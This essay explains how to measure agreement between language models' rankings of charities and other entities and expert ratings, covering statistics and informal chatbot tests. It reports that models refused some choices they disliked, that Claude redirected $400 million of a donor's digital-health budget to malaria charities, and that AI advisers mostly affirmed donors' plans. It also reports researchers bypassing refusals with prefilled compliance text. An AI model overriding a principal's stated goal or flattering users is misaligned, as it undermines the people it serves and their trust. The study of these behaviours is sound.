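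If A and C had instead tied at 15 to 15, the best scores would be about 1.25, 1 and 0.8, and the order would still be A, B, C. But the scores would predict that A beats B 56% of the time and C 61% of the time, while the actual rates were 67% and 50%. Checking predictions against results in this way is worthwhile because the fitted scores always produce an order, whether or not the choices support one.

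The *Elo* system, which comes from chess, uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 400 points corresponds to a score ten times as high, so if C has 1500 points in the original example, B has 1620 and A has 1741. Elo ratings change after every game, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was and on a constant called K, so recent games count for more. This makes sense for chess players, who may improve, but not for a model that stays the same between questions. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) notes that the Elo ranking can depend on the order of comparisons, whereas Bradley–Terry weighs them all equally. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) found that Elo rankings were sensitive to K and still unstable after more than 1,000 reshuffles of the order, and recommends against using Elo to rank language models.

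Slama and colleagues used a version of Elo that avoids the problem. In each repetition, every entity starts at 1500, and a single update at the end adds 32 points for each win above the number expected by chance and subtracts 32 for each win below it, which amounts to counting wins. For A, B and C, this gives average ratings of about 1515, 1500 and 1485. The order is right, but on the true Elo scale a 15-point lead would mean that A beats B 52% of the time rather than 67%. Readers can therefore use these ratings to order the entities but not to predict individual choices.

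Exact places in a long ranking are unreliable whatever the method. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, calculated the chance that the entity that truly belongs first wins all its comparisons when each pair is presented in both orders. For an error rate of *e* and a list of *N* entities, this is (1 − *e*)^(2(*N* − 1)). At an error rate of 5%, the chance is about 40% for 10 entities but less than 0.1% for 72. An entity can lose a few comparisons and still come first, and real errors probably cluster among entities that are close together. Still, a difference of one or two places in a list of 72 means very little.

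### The UK AI Security Institute study

Current work on models' preferences draws heavily on *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They asked models to choose between outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or the gift of a horse, and tested whether a *utility function* could describe the choices. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. They found that such functions fit the choices well, and better in larger models, and concluded that models develop value systems of their own.

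Slama and colleagues applied the approach to 72 entities and five leading models from two developers. They asked each model which of two entities "has the most positive impact on the world", five times for each of the 2,556 possible pairs. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities from best to worst for the world. The pairwise and direct rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 for every model.

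The next questions came from an imaginary lottery winner. Asking which of two entities should get $1,000 produced a ranking that correlated with the first pairwise ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. Asking how to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities produced one that correlated with it at 0.80 to 0.91.

The paper does not name the entities, so outsiders cannot look up their ratings and make the comparison themselves. Its appendix prints the prompts with the placeholder "[entity]" where the type should be, although one prompt, for sorting refusals, uses "entity/organisation". The researchers chose the 72 entities to cover many topics and balanced them by type of work. Since all of them could plausibly receive donations, they may well be charities or other nonprofits, but the paper does not specify this. It also withholds the names of the models and developers.

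These figures show consistency, not accuracy, since Slama and colleagues used no outside rating. In a control test, they asked the models to put the entities in alphabetical order, and the pairwise and direct rankings correlated at 0.999 or more. The alphabetical ranking was thus more consistent than the ranking by impact, even though alphabetical order doesn't measure how much good an entity does.

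The near-perfect match between preferences and donation advice is also not very surprising, because asking which entity does the most good for the world is close to asking which one deserves $1,000. Answering the first question arguably means estimating impact rather than stating a preference, so an outside rating of impact would be a suitable standard if the entities' names were public.

For the main results, the researchers got around refusals by starting the model's reply with a statement of compliance and repeating the question, up to 100 times, until they got a usable answer. In a separate run without the opening statement, they counted the attempts that each donation question needed. The less a model preferred an entity, the more often it refused, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Refusals rose especially sharply when the model preferred neither entity in the pair. One model gave no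 usable answer within 100 attempts for 37% of its questions. Discarding refusals would therefore have left the least data on the lowest-ranked entities.

The reasons for refusal also varied with preference. In three of the models, 96% to 99% of refusals involving the most-preferred quarter of entities were on the grounds that the choice was a personal decision, compared with 51% to 61% for the least-preferred quarter, where appeals to neutrality were more common.

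The rankings had little effect on how well the models performed tasks. Slama and colleagues gave models reading questions and said that a correct answer would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate, by less than one percentage point, when the money would go to an entity they preferred. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. There was also no clear effect on harder tasks that required software tools. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found that seven models did not write better essays when told that a good essay would bring about an outcome they had favoured in pairwise choices, although they did when told to try harder. A stable ranking may therefore describe how a model answers a certain type of question, and not anything it works towards. That would weaken the case for calling the ranking a value system, but the ranking could still be accurate.

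### Choices that do not form one order

Sometimes a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it makes each of those choices 20 times out of 30, every entity has 30 wins, and Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score even though the model has a clear favourite in every pair. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reported that the choices of leading models at the time often failed to form a single consistent order.

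Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend an old measure of this, the *coefficient of consistency*. The researcher counts the groups of three that form a cycle, divides by the largest number possible for a list of that length, and subtracts the result from 1. A value of 1 means there are no cycles, and 0 means there are as many as possible. The measure requires no outside rating or extra questions.

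A ranking can be free of cycles and still be unstable. A program that generated a new random order every day would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would change from day to day. When Pokharel and colleagues had three models set priorities among homeless households and emergency patients, Llama's choices contained the fewest cycles, while Qwen's rankings agreed best from run to run. They advise measuring both cycles and agreement between runs.

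Some cycles are only random slips between nearly equal entities. Chawla and colleagues tested seven openly available models on four lists of 50 items and found that slips could not explain all the cycles, even with the wording and order of options fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. In that account, the model in effect picks one of its rankings at random each time it answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings of US cities by population included one that placed Denver third, almost level with New York, and another that placed it 41st. Denver is really 19th, so an average of those rankings could put it in about the right place by accident.

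These models were fairly small, and the problem did not always appear. Gemma 4 31B, one of the newer ones, needed only one ranking for each list except the jokes. A researcher can hope for a single ranking on factual questions about well-known entities, but should check that the model has one.

The answer format can also matter. Gambee (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose between 12 tasks, from writing a poem to planning an attack on nuclear power plants. In one version the models answered freely, and in the other they had to pick an option in a fixed format. Gambee scored each task using a Bradley–Terry model, with doing nothing set at zero. Each task scored on the same side of zero in both formats, but some scores differed in size by more than chance would explain, partly because the models often refused to choose between two unpleasant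 tasks when they could answer freely.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can hide such problems. The researchers asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of examples and presenting each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the result in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. In one case, physical harm went from the worst of seven violations to the second least bad. Yet when the researchers averaged all the results, four of the five models produced neat and almost identical rankings. For at least three of those models, the average ranking matched none of the separate ones.

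This is a harsh test, because any change among the seven places counted, and the researchers read each choice from the first word of the answer, before the model could reason. The results are compatible with the correlations above 0.9 that Slama and colleagues found, because if only entities that are close together swap places, the correlation over a long and varied list will barely change.

Averaging over many of a model's answers reduces noise, so the average ranking will often agree with an outside rating better than a typical single answer does. But a donor who asks a chatbot once gets only a single answer. It is therefore worth calculating the agreement for each wording and order as well as for the average, and reporting the range.

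## Measuring agreement

Suppose a researcher has an expert ranking and a model ranking of the same eight charities, with 1 as the best rank.

| Charity | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rank | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Model rank | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The two rankings are similar, since every charity is only two places out and both rankings put A to D above E to H. But no charity has the same place in both, so the share of exact matches is 0%. A useful measure has to count near misses as partial agreement.

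### Comparing two rankings

*Spearman's ρ* (rho) is the most common choice. If *d* is the difference between an entity's two ranks and *n* is the number of entities, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Each difference in the example is 2, so each square is 4 and the squares add up to 32. That gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 32) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.62. Because of the squaring, one charity six places out lowers ρ as much as nine charities two places out. Spearman's ρ therefore suits cases where large misplacements matter most.

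*Kendall's τ* (tau) counts pairs of entities instead. If the two rankings put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Eight charities make 28 pairs. The rankings agree on 20 and disagree on 8, so τ = (20 − 8) ÷ 28 = 0.43. This value is easy to interpret because it means the model orders 71% of pairs as the experts do, compared with the 50% expected by chance. τ also suits a model ranking built from pairwise choices.

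For the same data, τ is usually closer to zero than ρ, so a τ lower than ρ does not mean worse agreement. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) cites a proof that ρ is about 1.5 times τ in large samples when the two rankings are unrelated. A τ from one study should therefore not be compared directly with a ρ from another.

Both statistics give the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. Someone who asks a chatbot where to donate sees only a few names, so *top-k overlap*, the number of entities that appear in the first *k* places of both rankings, may be more relevant. The experts' top three are C, B and A, and the model's are A, D and C, an overlap of two out of three. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a random order would share 1.1 of the three on average and at least two 29% of the time. The result also depends on *k*, since the overlap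 is complete with *k* = 4. The researcher should fix *k* in advance, preferably at the number of names that users will see.

### Ties and letter grades

Star ratings produce many ties. Tied entities usually get the average of the places they occupy, so two charities tied for first both get rank 1.5. The formula for ρ above is not exact when there are ties. The general method is to calculate the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks (de Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016, *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*).

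Ties also stop ρ and τ from reaching 1. Suppose the experts had given only stars, four each for A to D and three each for E to H. The model's order fits the stars perfectly, but ρ is 0.87 and τ is 0.57. τ-b, a version of τ that adjusts for ties, gives 0.76. Goodman and Kruskal's γ (gamma) leaves out every tied pair and gives 1. Pohle and colleagues favour γ because it can always reach 1. But here it covers only 16 of the 28 pairs, so the researcher should report the number of untied pairs with it.

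Ties can also occur when many scores reach the maximum. *JevBench* (2026) compared a short and a long version of the same test on 21 models. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.98. On one part of the test, the correlation was 0.84, only because most models tied at the maximum of 100.

For letter grades such as credit ratings, the simplest measure is the *average notch error*, the mean number of notches between the model's grade and the agency's. It has to ignore the direction of each error, because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. In the data that Golbayani and colleagues used, Standard and Poor's and Fitch differed by an average of 0.05 notches when direction was counted and 0.64 when it was ignored.

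A language model's average error in notches can be small simply because the companies' grades fall in a narrow range. Given the spread of grades that Golbayani and colleagues report for energy companies, a model that answered BBB every time would be off by about two notches on average. A language model with the same error would therefore have shown no ability to tell those companies apart.

The percentage of identical grades misleads for a similar reason. Suppose an agency rates 90 of 100 companies as safe, and a model calls 90 companies safe, chosen at random. They will agree on about 82 companies by luck. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

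κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here κ = (0.82 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0. The gap between percent agreement and kappa can also be wide in real data, though smaller than in this example. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) had people and five language models rate summaries of survey comments on a three-point scale. The models gave the same rating as the people 76% to 79% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 to 0.44. Titan Express matched the human ratings more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (78% against 76%) but had a lower kappa (0.35 against 0.44).

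Ordinary kappa treats a one-notch error as harshly as a ten-notch error. *Weighted kappa* sets a penalty for each size of error, usually the number of notches or its square, and compares the average penalty with what chance would produce:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

A model that always answers BBB has a kappa of 0. Because the correction for chance agreement depends on the mix of grades, kappas from different sets of companies are hard to compare.

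The choice between these measures and a rank correlation depends on whether the level of the ratings matters or only their order. A model that rates every company two notches too high has a perfect rank correlation and an average notch error of 2. An investor choosing between bonds might not mind this error, but a bank that lends only to companies above a certain grade would.

### How many entities are enough?

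A correlation from eight charities is very uncertain. An approximate 95% interval comes from the *Fisher transformation*, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the errors become roughly symmetrical. The steps for the example are:

- Transform: *z* = ½ ln((1 + 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62)) ≈ 0.72
- Find the margin: 1.96 ÷ √(8 − 3) ≈ 0.88
- Add and subtract: −0.15 to 1.60
- Transform back: −0.15 to 0.92

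The true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to close to perfect. The same calculation shows how the interval for an observed ρ of 0.62 narrows with more entities.

| Entities | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.15 to 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.03 to 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.38 to 0.78 |
| 150 | 0.51 to 0.71 |

Eleven entities are just enough for the correlation's confidence interval to exclude zero, which is a weak test. About 40 seems a sensible minimum, because it gives a margin of 0.2 either way, enough to tell weak agreement from strong. Similarly, *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, cites advice that 36 cases are enough for a correlation of 0.65 with a margin of 0.2. A margin of 0.1 requires about 150 entities.

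These figures are probably optimistic for rank correlations, because the simple margin was designed for Pearson's. Pohle and colleagues note that earlier work found the usual approximations for ρ and τ inaccurate, and they provide better ones, with software. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) simulated count data with ten cases and true correlations of 0.5 or less, and nearly all the methods it tried gave 95% intervals for ρ averaging more than 1 wide. The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should only when there were around 50 cases or more. Small samples also tend to understate ρ. In de Winter and colleagues' figures, when the true value is 0.79, the average estimate is 0.69 with five cases and 0.76 with 20.

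All these intervals assume that the entities are a sample from a larger set. If the researcher cares only about these eight charities, there is no sampling error, and the remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the two rankings.

To test whether one model agrees with experts better than another, a researcher can repeatedly draw a random sample of the entities both models ranked, calculate each model's correlation with the experts, and look at the spread of the difference. Checking whether the two models' intervals overlap is needlessly cautious. Using the sampling method on test scores, *JevBench* separated 172 of 210 pairs of models, compared with 153 by overlap.

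A high correlation can also depend on a few cases. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at companies. It compared how 12 models ranked on its benchmark with how they ranked on real changes, and found a ρ of 0.92. It then shuffled one set of scores 10,000 times, and a correlation that high almost never occurred (*p* = 0.0002). But leaving out two changes at US banks lowered ρ to 0.73. Leaving out a few entities at a time is an easy way to check for this, and it is just as useful for charities.

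### Correcting for unreliable rankings

Random error in either ranking usually pulls the correlation towards zero. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction:

corrected ρ = ρ / √(*r*_model × *r*_expert)

Here *r*_model and *r*_expert are reliabilities, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no random error. If they are 0.9 and 0.8 in the example, the corrected value is 0.62 ÷ √0.72 = 0.73. This estimates how well the rankings would agree if neither had random error. Spearman derived the formula for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for ranks. The correction also adds no information, and dividing the ends of the interval by √0.72 gives a wider interval, from −0.18 to more than 1.

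The formula can also give an upper limit on agreement. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared language models' judgments with workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. These averages had an estimated reliability of 0.093, so even a perfect measure of what the ratings were meant to capture would correlate with them at only about √0.093, or 0.30, though the paper warns that this limit rests on several assumptions. For ESG ratings, the limit is about 0.73 if the average correlation between raters, 0.54, is used as the reliability of one rater.

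The correction can be badly wrong when the reliabilities are low or poorly known. An observed correlation of 0.6 with two reliabilities of 0.5 becomes 1.2, which is impossible. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied the formula to two measures of how hard images are for a computer to classify, and got values above 1 or below −1 in 70 of 100 image categories. They advise correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and using the highest plausible value of each to keep the correction small.

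The interval should also allow for uncertainty in the reliabilities. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives a formula for this. With a correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5, each estimated from 100 cases, the usual interval runs from 0.95 to 1, but Moss's starts at 0.84.

The reliability used to correct a correlation has to be that of the ranking being correlated. If one run of the questions has a reliability of 0.6, the average of five runs has a reliability of (5 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 0.88, by the *Spearman–Brown formula*. A researcher who correlates the five-run average with the expert ranking but corrects with 0.6 will overstate the agreement. The runs should also differ in whatever the researcher regards as noise, since exact repeats of one prompt may agree almost perfectly. Li and Ni suggest treating a setting as noise only if the reported result doesn't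 specify it. By that rule, wording and order are noise, but rankings made with and without web search need separate results.

Errors that the two rankings share are a more serious problem for language models. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that errors can inflate a correlation as well as shrink it, and that Spearman's correction formula is right only when the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the model learned the experts' ratings in training, it also learned their mistakes, which raise the correlation, and the correction would then increase a figure that was already too high.

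Correcting for the model's unreliability also exaggerates how good the advice is for a donor who asks only once, because it removes noise that affects the answer the donor gets. In that case, it is better to correct for the experts' unreliability alone, which gives 0.62 ÷ √0.8 = 0.69. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also corrects only the human side of its comparison, but because it had no equivalent reliability for the models. It warns that underestimated reliabilities make the corrected correlations too high.

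### Long lists and short lists

The model and the experts place the same four charities in the top half, and ρ between their rankings of all eight is 0.62. Within each half, however, the model largely reverses the experts' order. Among A to D, the experts' order is C, B, A, D and the model's is A, D, C, B, which gives a ρ of −0.6. Among E to H, ρ is also −0.6.

Adding easy cases, by contrast, raises ρ. Suppose the researcher adds two notorious charities that both the experts and the model rank ninth and tenth. Then ρ rises from 0.62 to 0.81, although the model's ranking of the original eight has not changed.

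Statisticians call the drop in correlation within a narrow group *restriction of range*. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, and someone selects the group using the expert scores alone, the correlation within the group is

*r*_group = *k* × *r*_all / √(1 − *r*_all² + *k*² × *r*_all²)

where *k* is the group's standard deviation on the expert scores divided by that of the full list. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.8 with experts' scores across 300 charities, and the recommended ones are only a third as spread out as the full list. The expected correlation among the recommended ones is 0.27 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.41. The model is no worse at judging these charities, but they differ less from one another.

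A correlation across all charities therefore shows whether the model can steer a donor away from poor charities, while one within GiveWell's Top Charities shows whether it can help a donor who already has GiveWell's list. University admissions are a close parallel. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school. The entrance test correlated at 0.57 with later success among all applicants, but at 0.37 among the 20% admitted. They quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it orders the people it selected.

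Part of the drop in that simulation occurred because the school also considered grades. Admitted students with low test scores therefore tended to have high grades, which hid some of the test's value. Running the formula above in reverse to recover the full correlation gave an answer that was 0.10 too low on average, even after an adjustment for grades. An evaluator that selects charities partly for openness or room for more funding would create the same problem.

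Developers of machine translation systems, for example, judge them with automatic scores and check those scores against human ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined a 2019 competition in which the leading scores correlated with human ratings at up to 0.9 across all systems. When they kept only the best four systems, the correlation fell towards zero or below it for 7 of 18 language pairs. For English to German, one score's correlation fell from 0.92 across 22 systems to −0.01 after they removed two outliers. These are Pearson correlations, which are more sensitive to outliers than ρ.

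Mathur and colleagues also warn against reading much into correlations from four systems. In German-to-English translation, one score agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation with their ratings was −1 on the top four. A negative correlation among GiveWell's four Top Charities would be equally weak evidence against a model.

A narrow range also makes the expert rating less reliable. Suppose the rating has a reliability of 0.9 across all charities, meaning that 90% of the variance in scores is real and 10% is noise. In a group where the real differences are a third as large, their variance is a ninth as large, which is equal to the noise, so the reliability falls to 0.5. Researchers should therefore never use the reliability from the whole list to correct a correlation within a narrower group. It is best to report agreement both over the whole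 list and within bands, such as recommended and other charities, with the number of entities in each.

### Baselines to beat

A correlation means little until the researcher knows what a cruder method would have achieved on the same entities.

*Random order* is the lowest baseline. It gives a ρ of 0 on average, but with eight entities about one random order in 20 reaches at least 0.64. About 6% reach the example's 0.62, so chance alone could explain that result.

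*Order by size*, which ranks companies by market value or total assets and charities by yearly income, is much harder to beat. Golbayani and colleagues describe earlier research which found that company size and market value influenced US credit ratings more than European ones. If size alone correlates with the ratings at 0.55, a model that reaches 0.60 has added little.

*Order by prominence* ranks entities by a count such as visits to their Wikipedia pages or mentions in the news. A model that favoured familiar names would do about as well as this baseline. A model that beats it may still favour prominent entities, and testing for this requires a comparison with prominence held constant.

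*RehearsalBench* reports baselines of this kind. Ranking its 12 models by price put 67% of pairs in the right order, compared with 60% for a popular leaderboard. The leaderboard listed only 11 of the models, so its figure covers 55 pairs rather than 66. A strict comparison would use only the entities that all the methods cover.

Where ratings change slowly, an old rating is another baseline, and often the strongest. No machine-learning method that Golbayani and colleagues tested predicted more than 85% of credit ratings correctly, while repeating the previous quarter's rating gets about 90% right. But repeating the old rating misses every change, and their decision trees detected 68% to 89% of changes, depending on the industry.

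## Charities: model recommendations against charity evaluators

No published study seems to have correlated a language model's ranking of many charities with GiveWell's estimates or Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations. The evidence is informal, and most of it comes from small tests by people who already favour the charities these evaluators recommend.

The UK AI Security Institute study measured donation advice carefully but did not disclose which entities it used. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) named theirs. They asked three models to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would like $10 to go to various recipients, including UNICEF, an animal charity called The Humane League, and the Chinese Communist Party. They then told the models to send bitcoin to each recipient with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. The models tended to try more often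 for recipients they had rated higher, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because there were fewer than 20 recipients, the 0.42 correlation could be due to chance. *Value Leakage* did not compare the models' ratings with those of charity evaluators, which don't rate political parties.

### Two tests from the Effective Altruism Forum

The two most direct tests appeared on a website for followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators are both closely associated with the movement.

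Joey and Lorenzo, in *Answer Engine Optimisation* (2026), put six questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok in a one-hour exercise on 31 January 2026. They used private browsing so that earlier chats would not affect the answers, and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched evidence-based recommendations.

| Subject of the question | Mean mark |
|---|---|
| The world's best charities | 4.3 |
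| The best charities for helping other people | 4.2 |
| The most impactful charities | 3.5 |
| Ways to help more people | 3.2 |
| The best non-profits in Africa | 2.2 |
| Ways to help animals | 1.3 |

The three chatbots reliably named the Against Malaria Foundation in response to the four general questions, and sometimes named GiveWell's other three Top Charities and GiveDirectly. All three also devoted at least a third of their responses to local charities and causes the donor personally cares about. For Africa, they listed the continent's largest non-profits. For animals, they concentrated on pets, wildlife and sponsoring individual animals, and said almost nothing about farms.

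The scores are a poor measure of agreement with GiveWell. Joey and Lorenzo gave higher marks to answers that mentioned effective altruism more often or earlier, or that encouraged follow-up questions about it, and they call their own scoring biased. Grok averaged 3.7, Gemini 2.9 and ChatGPT 2.8. Grok came first partly because it brought up shrimp welfare and threats to humanity's survival, neither of which GiveWell rates. Joey and Lorenzo left out Claude because it required an account, but a reader who asked it the same questions and scored its answers placed it between Grok and the other two.

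The second test, *The AIs seem like EAs* (9 May 2026), asked seven models from four developers, "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" It ran some models with different amounts of reasoning, for ten configurations in total. Global health charities of the kind GiveWell recommends came first in eight of the ten answers, second in GPT-5.4's and fourth in Grok 4.1's. Only three answers included the kind of animal charity that effective altruists favour, each time in second place. Six included reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

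The author also scored how openly each answer relied on effective altruism. Two answers named it as the right approach, three applied its principles without naming it, two cited a related organisation or method with approval, and three did none of these.

This test compared causes rather than charities. GiveWell looks only for the best ways to help poor people in low-income countries, and has not concluded that this does more good than helping farmed animals. A model that puts global health first matches GiveWell's choice of field, but might still pick the wrong health charities. When an answer did not rank its causes, the author treated the order of mention as a ranking, though it may not have been one. The question also asks for a preference, so an evaluator's figures could not have shown any answer to be wrong.

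### How much the wording matters

Five days after the test, the author added a caveat that the results depended more on the prompt than they first seemed to. The author's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, had asked the free versions of three chatbots what they would do if they had some money to give away. On the same 0-to-3 scale, Claude's answer scored 2, ChatGPT's 1 and Gemini's 0.

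Most of the difference came from the free version of ChatGPT, which answered without extended reasoning. But even with reasoning switched on, asking "what would you do with it?" drew answers noticeably less typical of effective altruism than asking "where would you give it?" Starting the question with the chatbot's name also seemed to affect the answers.

One reader of *The AIs seem like EAs* worried that Claude can see a user's saved instructions even in a private chat, so they put the question to the models through a service that bypasses those settings, and found the same pattern. Another reader asked Claude how to think about *tzedakah*, the Jewish obligation to give, and roughly one paragraph in six still recommended the kind of giving that effective altruists favour.

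The same reader got similar results from three Chinese models, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. DeepSeek's answer named funds run by GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators. The pattern is therefore not limited to American developers. However, the reader asked in English, and another reader objected that a model asked in English would naturally repeat English-language opinion. Nobody reported trying the question in Chinese. Someone who tried French and Spanish on ChatGPT and Gemini saw little change from English, but was surprised by how much the answers varied between attempts. This variation is a reason for caution about a table with one answer per configuration.

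Another reader asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral to divide $1 million, and none of them gave anything to animals. These were probably the weaker models that companies offer without an account, which are also the ones many donors would use.

A chatbot may also adapt its advice to the person asking. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment on how much to donate, in which 87% of AI advisers affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47% of human advisers. The AI advice had no clear effect on the amounts people gave. The experiment did not test the choice of charity, but a chatbot that readily approves of a donor's plans might also approve of the donor's favourite charity.

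### Why general questions fit GiveWell better

One reader of the May test suggested that the model may have absorbed a consensus from its training text. Most people who think about giving already have a cause in mind, such as a local hospital or a disease in the family. Those who write about where to give without a cause in mind are disproportionately effective altruists, so a model that simply gave the most common answer would sound like an effective altruist.

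The reader suggested a different prompt, in which a parent back from the hospital with an injured son feels lucky and asks how to help others. In a couple of attempts, Gemini's answers contained nothing resembling effective altruism. The author replied that the original question did not require an impartial answer either, since a model could have chosen a cause related to AI or one that the company that built it cares about.

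The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain where the impartial default came from. The most obvious possible source is training text. The hospital prompt is also weak evidence, because two of Gemini's three configurations had already scored 0 on the original question.

The January test provides somewhat better evidence. When Joey and Lorenzo asked the three chatbots why their answers contained so little about farmed animals, all three gave figures on the scale of the problem and cited sources close to effective altruism. The chatbots evidently had access to this material, from training or from a search, but had not used it in their first answers. That fits the idea that a question's wording determines which body of writing a model draws on, since most people who write about helping animals probably have pets and wildlife in mind. However, the follow-up question named farmed animals, which was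 a strong hint.

Part of the gap between 4.3 and 1.3 comes from how the questions were worded. "How can I help animals?" doesn't mention charities, so volunteering at a shelter is a reasonable answer, but Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025) lists only organisations, including the Good Food Fund in China and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira in Brazil. "Non-profits in Africa" could mean African organisations, which GiveWell doesn't rank as a group. A fairer question would have been "Which charities prevent the most animal suffering per dollar?"

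Prominence may also explain some of the answers. The African lists seemed to follow revenue, and Joey and Lorenzo thought Gemini and Grok had listed the largest instead of the best. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations for restaurants, cafes and bars, reports that popularity affects open recommendations too. It also notes that researchers disagree about the direction of the bias, since one study found a language model less biased towards popular items than older recommendation software.

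Even on general questions, where the chatbots match GiveWell well, their choices do not closely follow its cost figures. The chatbots named the Against Malaria Foundation most reliably, but by GiveWell's averages it costs the most per life saved of the four Top Charities. The differences are too small to call the chatbots wrong, but we would expect this pattern if they were repeating a well-known name rather than comparing costs.

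Some of ChatGPT's answers came from poor searches. It based much of one answer about "impactful" charities on a page from an Indian website of doubtful quality, and its African answer mainly on a single page whose link no longer worked. Joey and Lorenzo concluded from the broken link that ChatGPT had remembered the page, but a search index can also keep a page after it disappears from the web.

Developers could also have trained these views in deliberately. The May test's author doubts this, because the tendency seemed no stronger in Claude than in ChatGPT or Gemini. On the giving question alone, Claude's three answers averaged 2.0 on the scale of reliance on effective altruism, compared with 1.3 for the GPT models and 1.0 for Gemini. But with a second question, about the most moral jobs, included, Claude and Gemini both averaged 1.8 and the GPT models 1.5. Six answers per developer are too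 few to settle the matter.

A model's opinions about giving can also come from text that isn't about charities. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that training a model on stories changed its stated beliefs about whether to give to meet present needs or to reduce future risks.

### AI agents and large budgets

In some tests, models had to choose a charity and then act on the choice. The AI Village, a project of AI Digest, gives several AI agents their own computers and a shared goal. In 2025 the goal was to raise money for a charity of their choice. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that the agents picked Helen Keller Intl on the first day and raised $1,481 for it, plus $503 for Malaria Consortium.

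Both are GiveWell Top Charities, but the agents looked them up rather than arriving at them independently. This worked well for the donors. According to AI Digest's *o1*, a machine-written summary of one agent's activity, that agent had researched GiveWell's top charities. The agents' final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, described both choices as "GiveWell-recommended".

A year later, a group of newer and more capable agents chose Doctors Without Borders, which is not one of GiveWell's Top Charities. In an appeal for donations, the agent Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited "EA-aligned analysis" for the choice but named no evaluator. The choice may still have been a good one, but the appeal shows that a model can use the language of effective altruism without following the evaluators' lists. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) notes that people could talk to the agents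 in 2025 but not in 2026, so human suggestions may have influenced the earlier choice. Two choices, one from each year, are also too few to show a trend.

A test from September 2026 is an exception to the rule that models depart from GiveWell's recommendations when asked narrow questions. Vota (2026), in *I Gave Frontier AI Models $1 Billion for Digital Health*, told GPT, Claude and Gemini to act as the chief investment officer of a new foundation, with $1 billion from a donor who wanted it spent quickly on digital health in low- and middle-income countries. Claude moved $400 million of the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, Helen Keller Intl and Malaria Consortium. GPT put $250 million into digital health and $500 million into Gavi, which funds vaccines. Gemini spread the spending over seven years.

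Claude divided $400 million by GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life and concluded that the money would avert 72,727 deaths. As Vota points out, this assumes that every extra dollar does as much good as the average one, which is doubtful for so large a sum. GPT calculated a cost per life for Gavi, $1,487.50, but did not apply it to its own $500 million for that reason. Comparing only the names of the charities would have favoured Claude, whose portfolio was closer to GiveWell's list, even though GPT was more careful about the reasoning behind such figures.

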